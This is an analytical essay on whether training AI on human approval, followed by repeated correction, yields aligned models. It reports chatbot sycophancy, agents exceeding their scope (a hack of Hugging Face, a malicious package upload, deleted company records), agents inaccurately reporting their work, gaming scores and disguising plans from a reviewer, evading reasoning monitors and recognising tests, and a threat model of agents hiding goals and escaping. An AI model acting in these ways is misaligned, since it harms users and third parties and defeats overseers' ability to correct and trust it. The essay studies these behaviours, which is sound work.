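In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, gave a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". The score put this version in second place, as Tech Edition (2025) reported, but developers could not get it. Meta's website described the experimental version as optimised for conversationality.

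LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. Some readers found the winning answers obnoxious. A comment that appeared on the newsletter thezvi listed steps for winning votes, starting with praising the user, though this was one person's impression. The version that Meta had actually released came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Most of the models ranked above it had been available for some time.

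Meta answered that it experiments with many versions. LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, and the submitted model had "Experimental" in its name. LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (statement also reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also said it was changing its policies.

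The voters read both answers without being deceived about either and preferred the chatty one, so the ranking correctly recorded what they liked. People were wrong to treat the ranking as a measure of general ability. Without Meta's training details, nobody can say how much of the 30-place difference came from flattery and how much from length, formatting or real improvements in conversation.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million contests among 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 variants privately on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. The site let a few companies do this and publish only the score they preferred. This inflates the result even if nobody tunes a model to score well. If 27 equally good variants each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too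 high.

Singh and colleagues also raised the share of the site's data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a test drawn from the site's own prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as fitting the site's peculiarities at the expense of general quality. That is likely part of it, but the model may also have become more useful, since people really type these prompts, and a test drawn from the same site can't separate the two effects. Either way, the advantage is unequal, because Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. The team acknowledges that several members work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

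### How often chatbots take the user's side

Neither of these cases shows how much an ordinary chatbot flatters. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on messages in which people describe something they have done or plan to do. It calculated the share of replies that approved of the action, counting only those that explicitly approved or disapproved.

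The first set contained 3,027 requests for advice, each with a reply from Reddit users or a professional columnist. People approved 39% of the time, and the models approved about 48 percentage points more often, which would put them at roughly 87%. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The third set contained 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto work, and the models approved 47% of the time.

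Cheng and colleagues summarize these results by saying that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, and news reports such as ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* repeated the figure. The 49% appears to be the average of the three results in percentage points, not a relative increase. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts for which the human rate was zero.

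The 51% result for those posts is also weaker than it looks, because a model that chose at random would side with half of the posters. That figure alone can't distinguish flattery from poor moral judgment. The requests for advice are better evidence because the models approved far more often than people who answered the same questions. But most replies took no explicit side, and the median model's rate is based on 885 of the 3,027. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the other replies in different ways.

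Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the models in an earlier version of the study, posted under the same title. They ranged from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to small open models such as Llama 3 8B, and the tests ran from March to August 2025. All 11 models flattered users to some degree, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 therefore apparently worsened a habit that GPT-4o already had.

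There is less evidence on the models of 2026. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from OpenAI, with different standing instructions:

| Instructions to GPT-5.4-mini | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy after repeated pushback |
|---|---|---|
| put accuracy above agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| none (the default) | 71.7% | 59.6% |
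| put agreement above accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The first column of results comes from questions about users' opinions on language research, and the second from factual questions on which a simulated user kept arguing for another answer. An instruction to care about accuracy recovered 22 points that the default model had lost under pressure, much as a request for truthful answers had improved the choices of Claude 2's reward model. But one small model can't represent the strongest systems now available, and the test doesn't show which stage of training produced the default behavior.

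### What flattery does to the people who rate it

Cheng and colleagues also tested how such replies affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the poster wrong but GPT-4o had not, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got approval with those who got disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

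| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| imagined dilemma, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| imagined dilemma, supposed human or AI adviser | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither warm wording nor the belief that a human had written the reply affected these judgments. In letters to the other person, half of the people who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest. Yet people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the approving chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues found that, in written comments, people called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one.

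These experiments probably overstate the effect of flattery. Cheng and colleagues had instructed the other chatbot in the live conversations to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, so the table shows the difference between the effects of approval and condemnation. They had tried neutral replies, but people often took these as approval. They also measured people's intentions straight after a single conversation, which may differ from what people go on to do.

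A study that compared flattering and neutral chatbots found smaller effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with a chatbot every other day. Some got a flattering chatbot and others a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single flattering conversation about a conflict blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's view no less, than those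 who had a neutral one. Some of the effect Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from disapproval sobering people rather than from flattery.

The evidence that people like flattery is more consistent, with one exception. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, then asked which they would most want to continue with. The flattering one received 54.6% of the choices. People who picked it said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas people who picked the challenging one were more likely to praise its objective advice.

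Strong training would exaggerate this majority preference, and also the slight preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found among raters. Suppose the other two chatbots split the remaining choices evenly and the starting model uses each style a third of the time. The ideal trained model then flatters 74% of the time with β at 0.5 and more than 99.9% of the time with β at 0.1. In the second case, the 45% of people who wanted something else would hardly ever get it unless the model could tell who they were.

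The exception comes from Naveed and Fain, who had 200 people discuss policy questions and 198 others revise emails with differently instructed versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the default. But they rated the two flattering versions no better than the default. With about 50 people for each version, the experiments could have missed a modest difference. If the result holds, people reward a chatbot for being about as agreeable as it already is, and training on their ratings would be less likely to make it much more agreeable. Which version people used also made no detectable difference to the quality of their emails or to how often they changed their opinions, so the more agreeable chatbots did no visible harm in these tasks.

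### Why the ratings themselves become unreliable

If a chatbot wrongly convinces someone that they were right in a quarrel, that person will sincerely rate the advice as good. Developers who compare ratings before and after a change to the chatbot will then see an improvement.

The mix of people giving the ratings can also change. Suppose that half of 1,000 users enjoy flattery and half dislike it, and that a flattering chatbot keeps 80% of the first group and 60% of the second each month. After three months, 256 of the first group and 108 of the second remain, so about 70% of the remaining users enjoy flattery. Approval of the chatbot has risen even though nobody has changed their mind. These rates are invented, but people in the experiments were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot, and OpenAI includes patterns of use in its A/B tests.

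The standard people judge a chatbot by may also change as they use it. In the three-week study, people felt better understood by the chatbot as time went on, and they felt almost as well understood by the flattering one as by the people in their lives. Their later ratings would then be based on a different standard from their earlier ones. This is a very mild version of the error that Hibbard admitted in 2012.

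Knowing about the flattery is of limited help. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) could recognise it, rating chatbots designed to flatter 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than chatbots designed not to. But warning labels changed how people perceived sycophantic AI without changing its influence on them, according to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses online discussions in which some ChatGPT users no longer trusted its evaluations, while others welcomed the validation as emotional support during difficult times.

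Still, people's considered views differ from their clicks. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. A developer could give such views more weight than momentary reactions and still be training on human feedback. But developers get millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free, while considered judgments are scarcer and cost money to collect.

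### What the public record leaves open

Outsiders could study the Llama 4 case because LMArena published the votes. OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update included no figures from its A/B test and no measure of flattery before or after the change. OpenAI was unusually frank about its mistakes, but only OpenAI could check its explanation, which it offered a week after the release.

Even full figures would leave several possible causes, because the update changed several things at once and a chatbot's manner also depends on its pretraining, its demonstrations, any AI judges and its system prompt. Yao and colleagues found that pretrained models already defer to claims in a prompt. The public would have seen much the same flattering chatbots whether approval training created that tendency or merely failed to remove it. Telling these explanations apart takes controlled training runs, which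 a company can do but a user can't.

Public incidents provide even less evidence about machines that seize their reward signal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, judged that August that they did so mainly to understand how their hacking test scored them. The test's scorer did not measure human approval.

GPT-4o was also far weaker than the machine in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. OpenAI replaced it in about a day, and the model had no way to prevent this.

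## Whether repeated correction has worked

Defenders of human feedback accept that the first reward model may be wrong, because they expect people to notice its faults and correct them, much as OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o. Silver and Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers can often correct a misaligned reward gradually, by trial and error. If a machine were told to make as many paperclips as possible, they expect that signs of human concern would change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. People manage one another in the same way, changing the goals they set when they see someone gaming them.

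The argument is strong when applied to RLHF. Each new version of a model differs only modestly from the last, so its new faults are small when they first appear. Users and developers read its answers, raters compare them, and the next reward model learns from labels on the cases that the previous one got wrong. Nobody has to predict a fault like molecular smileys if somebody notices it when it first appears. This is a serious answer to Yudkowsky's complaint that no one would ever label the odd cases, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about regularly updated rewards supports it.

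The argument holds only if people can see the error and have time to act on it before it does damage they can't undo. Faults that people can't see can also make reported improvement larger than the true improvement. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which testers can see 60, and each round of correction removes half of the visible ones. After five rounds about two visible faults remain, so the testers record a fall of 97%. But the 40 they can't see all remain, so the true fall is 58%.

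### Faults that shrank from one model to the next

Efforts to correct flattery have had mixed results. OpenAI removed the worst of it by withdrawing the GPT-4o update, but every chatbot that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025 flattered users to some degree, and the small OpenAI model that Naveed and Fain tested in 2026 still agreed with users most of the time. The two studies used different questions, so they can't show whether flattery had weakened, but it persisted after a year of attention to the problem.

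OpenAI and Anthropic have published clearer before-and-after figures for a different fault, in which AI agents do things people haven't authorised. These cases test the claim that developers can correct faults, although human approval probably didn't cause this one.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its intended scope. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about. A score of zero also doesn't rule out occasional failures. A model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 100 runs.

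Anthropic's case began with security exercises in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and fifteen systems installed it.

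Anthropic later recreated elements of these incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic was unsure how far to trust these numbers, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

Anthropic also looked for the origin of what it called biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. It found no single root cause, but the habit had become less common over successive models, and adding more training exercises aimed at alignment reduced it on a test it had kept separate from training. This supports the correction argument, since it suggests a developer can reduce a fault without knowing where it came from, though the developer would have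 little idea of when the fault might return.

### An experiment on ten known faults

The most systematic test of correction so far used AI agents as the researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner described it in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), based on their work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, invented facts and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants). For each fault, they picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that showed it clearly.

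Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. Agents shared their results and built on one another's code. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result had closed. If a model started at 40% on a test and reached 70%, half the gap had closed. Each fault had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined their scores with a geometric mean. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore gets zero, although its ordinary average is 40%. This made it hard to score well by exploiting the quirks of a single test.

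On all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. The methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with them also did better than untrained models in nearly all conversations run by Petri, a program in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge scores the worst thing that happens. Anthropic puts the share of the gap closed at 26% to 96%, depending on the fault.

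Sycophancy seems to have been among the harder problems to correct. When Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy experiment to see which parts of their system mattered, the complete version closed only 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another. An earlier automated system had also reduced sycophancy, as Zhang, Sleight and Benton reported in *A3* in March 2026.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours devising methods. On every fault where the researchers proposed something, the agents' best method closed more of the gap. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it.

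One of the study's side experiments, in which the agents optimised for only one test of a fault and the improvement did not carry over to new tests, matters more for the correction argument than the contest does. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues pushed the agents towards more novel methods. The resulting method for sycophancy scored at least as well on the tests it was optimised for, but did worse in Petri's conversations. Both are small cases of a proxy improving without the thing it stands for, and Chen and colleagues noticed them only because they had a second measure that nobody was optimising.

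The corrections also lowered scores for following precise instructions in all ten of the main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their samples were so small that only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points counted, and none of the declines in these scores disqualified a method.

Finally, the agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring model confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 of them, an agent simply trained the same model again, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others copied the format of the tests into their training data, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the model that reviewed proposals. None of the reported results came from a cheating method. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more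 determined one might manipulate the scoring.

In a last experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of about 2,400 training examples closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, with the full training, closed 72%. But the 65% was measured with Petri, the same program whose scores Sonnet 5 used to choose its examples. The early version had also received some training on good behaviour, so the examples may have worked mainly by strengthening habits it had begun to learn.

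These results make it hard to argue that faults in trained models cannot be repaired. But they cover faults that someone had already named and could measure, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models go through.

### Corrections that don't rely on ratings

Hardly any of the repair methods in that study used human approval. About three-quarters of the methods built their training material from the small model's own answers. Nearly all the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

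In one recipe that an agent added to the shared survey, the trainer asks the model a question plainly, asks it again with a user's mistaken opinion attached, and trains the model to make its second answer match its first. Nobody has to judge which answer is better, so a rater's preference for agreement can't affect the training. The method relies on the assumption that the model answers better when nobody is pressing it. If the plain answer is wrong and the user is right, the same training would teach the model to keep its error.

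Written principles are the other main substitute for ratings, and Anthropic has used them since Constitutional AI. They remove one cause of sycophancy, because fatigue and a liking for praise can affect human raters but not a written principle. The reward is still a proxy, though, because a model has to judge whether an answer satisfies the principle, and its judgment depends on its own interpretation of words like "truthful". In 2008, such words would have been magical categories. They work now to the extent that pretraining has given the judging model roughly the right concepts, but a model that can't check a claim has the same difficulty as a human rater who can't check it.

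The measured effects of correction are uneven. Asking for truthful or accurate answers reduced flattery in both Claude 2's reward model and GPT-5.4-mini. But Claude 2's training included AI judgments of harmlessness, and some kinds of flattery still increased. Evidently, a principle about one part of a model's behaviour does not correct a flawed reward for another part.

Petri's judge also works from written principles, using a rubric to score each fault from 1 to 10. In the August study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. An AI model's reading of written rules therefore helped decide both how to correct the models and whether the correction had worked. If the judge shares a blind spot with the model it is judging, the correction and the evaluation will both miss the same fault.

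### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported on the internal tests behind the decision. According to Rai's (2026) summary in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

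This model's predecessor had scored 0% on OpenAI's test of whether a model exceeds its scope. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is complete. That improvement may help to explain the relapse. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while also letting it push through obstacles.

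If training rewards finishing the job, an agent that gets past a broken tool earns more reward than one that stops to report it, and the same may be true of an agent that gets past a missing permission. Removing the first fault can then bring back the second. OpenAI has not said that this happened, and at the time of the decision it still planned to look for the cause. Chen and colleagues did treat the general problem as real. When their agents worked on all ten faults at once, they rejected any method that made another fault significantly worse.

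Defenders of correction can fairly count the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as a success. OpenAI released GPT-4o because users liked it, despite some testers' unease. This time it trusted its alignment tests and held the model back. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI would keep the same underlying model and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, which puts the correction argument into practice.

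The first public result came in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, so in this respect two months of correction had not brought the model back to the level of GPT-6.

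The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had earlier found that Astra models could evade such monitors mainly when researchers instructed them to, and that they broke restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The new findings weaken the evidence from any test, because a model that can recognise a test may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, deliberately or not. They don't prove that the newer model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is checking.

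### Errors that people missed

Anthropic's account of its four incidents shows that a developer can look for a fault and still miss it. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a group of transcripts, and Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, which had happened in January, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

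On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. Anthropic revised this view after researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcripts, with stronger hints that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

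An automated monitor made the same mistake. Anthropic tested new programs that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that no real harm was occurring. Wen and colleagues saw the same problem with their student programmers, but here it arose at the stage where a developer looks for errors to correct. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer, so training that rewarded its public answers would have rewarded the less candid ones.

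### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Another way to avoid rewarding what merely looks good is to reward actual results. Silver and Sutton object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert approves or rejects an agent's advice without seeing its consequences. They think this limits performance because the agent can't discover strategies that its raters don't appreciate. They prefer "grounded rewards", which come from the agent's environment. A health assistant could use the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor could use exam results.

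Some of the grounded signals come from people. Silver and Sutton mention users who report whether a cake was tasty, how tired they are after exercise or how much a headache hurts. These reports come after the event, like the hindsight ratings in *RLHS*. Silver and Sutton also include pleasure, pain, hunger and "likes" in a long list of measurable quantities, but they don't mention smiles or facial expressions.

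To make such an agent do what its user wants, a neural network would combine the signals into a single reward suited to the user's goal. If the goal is fitness, it might reward a mixture of steps, sleep and heart rate. The user would also say how satisfied they are, and this feedback would adjust the mixture. Suppose the network rewards only steps, and the agent recommends walks at midnight. The user says they are unhappy, the network gives more weight to sleep, and the agent starts recommending walks at noon. Silver and Sutton describe this as two levels of optimisation, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals optimised below it.

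Silver and Sutton's proposal is closer to Hibbard's 2004 design than to his 2001 one, because people's responses keep correcting the reward while the agent learns how to act. But their agent serves a particular user's goals and mostly earns its reward from things like exam results, whereas Hibbard's machine was rewarded for everyone's happiness. Their reference list does not include Hibbard.

Silver came closer to Hibbard when he explained the idea on a podcast. He imagined a system that has the overall goal of supporting human well-being and understands people's "distress signals and their happiness signals". If it made so many paperclips that people became distressed, it would change course. He said he did not claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would need an enormous amount of research.

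### Byrnes's objection and the replies to it

Steven Byrnes quotes the podcast in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will learn mainly from its own experience, but disagrees that anyone knows how to give it good aims. If happiness signals are part of the reward, he writes, the AI can get more reward by forcing people to show happiness or modifying them so that they do. This is the error Hibbard admitted in 2012. The other signals have similar flaws. For example, an agent rewarded for the user's step count could strap the step counter to a paint shaker.

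Byrnes isn't reassured that feedback can adjust the mixture. He imagines 100 signals whose weights the system can change, and argues that a powerful agent would do something terrible under every possible setting, calling the range of settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". This claim is too strong for a weak agent, which can't force anyone to do anything and will probably find that good advice is the easiest way to raise a user's fitness. Byrnes also leaves out that users can report tricks, such as a step counter attached to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton's plan works only if users notice such tricks and are still free to object.

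Byrnes grants that correction has worked so far. In what he calls the usual agent debugging loop, developers train an agent and watch what it does. If it does something they didn't intend, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent learned to collect points by spinning in circles, and its designers could respond by rewarding progress around the course. Byrnes expects this loop to keep working for a while and to keep producing impressive and profitable systems.

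Repeated correction fails, he argues, once an agent can plan well enough to work around its developers. An agent that expects its developers to switch it off if they learn its goals will hide those goals, and may copy itself somewhere they can't reach. A penalty teaches an agent not to repeat ordinary mistakes, but a penalty that arrives after the agent has escaped or rewritten its own reward comes too late to teach it anything.

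Byrnes adds that warning signs may not help. Developers would see an agent try and fail to conceal something, train it until they saw no more attempts, and conclude that they had fixed the problem. But from outside, an agent that has stopped concealing things looks the same as one that has become better at it.

The objection concerns agents that learn nearly everything by reinforcement. Byrnes does not apply it fully to today's chatbots. He takes their apparent kindness as some evidence that they really are kind, but he sees signs of worse behaviour where reinforcement learning plays a larger part.

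One reader of the essay thought that developers might have to solve the problem to make further progress at all. An agent that constantly games its reward would write papers that look good and code that doesn't work, so it couldn't become very capable until someone found a general cure, which would also help with safety. Byrnes answered that a simple reward button would be enough for commercial purposes. A person could ask the agent for a billion dollars and press the button only after the money had arrived and the accounts had been checked. That would get useful work out of an agent with bad aims until it could seize the button.

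In the same exchange, Byrnes doubted that a button could get good safety research out of such an agent. He argued that anyone can see whether the money is in the bank, but safety researchers have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound, so an agent rewarded for convincing them would learn to be convincing. His opponent thought that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. The August study supports the opponent where a good test exists, but Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge.

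Another reader doubted that reinforcement learning must produce a schemer, because intelligent people have many loosely connected likes and aversions, and most don't spend their lives calculating how to get the most reward. Byrnes agreed that an agent need not want the reward signal itself, just as he doesn't want to take an addictive drug that he knows would feel good. But he thought that an agent trained with a button would still want the button pressed, and that this would be dangerous enough.

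In a third reply, someone accepted that corrections will work in every case people test until, at some level of AI ability, they stop working, and argued that the danger depends on when this happens. If corrections fail early, before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to deal with the problem. If they fail very late, AI systems may already have done the necessary safety research. The dangerous case is in between, when AI can speed up its own development but can't yet be trusted to make itself safe. One objection was that the hopeful version of early failure assumes companies learn from their failures, and that so far they have not.

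In Chen and colleagues' study, agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training and had a ready-made test. The researchers worry that harder faults may show up only after an agent has worked for days, and that developers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Abilities are easier to measure, so they may improve faster than anyone can find and correct the faults that come with them. The agents in Anthropic's incidents had worked for between 10 and 34 hours. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, deleted records at a real company, and retraining the model would not restore them.
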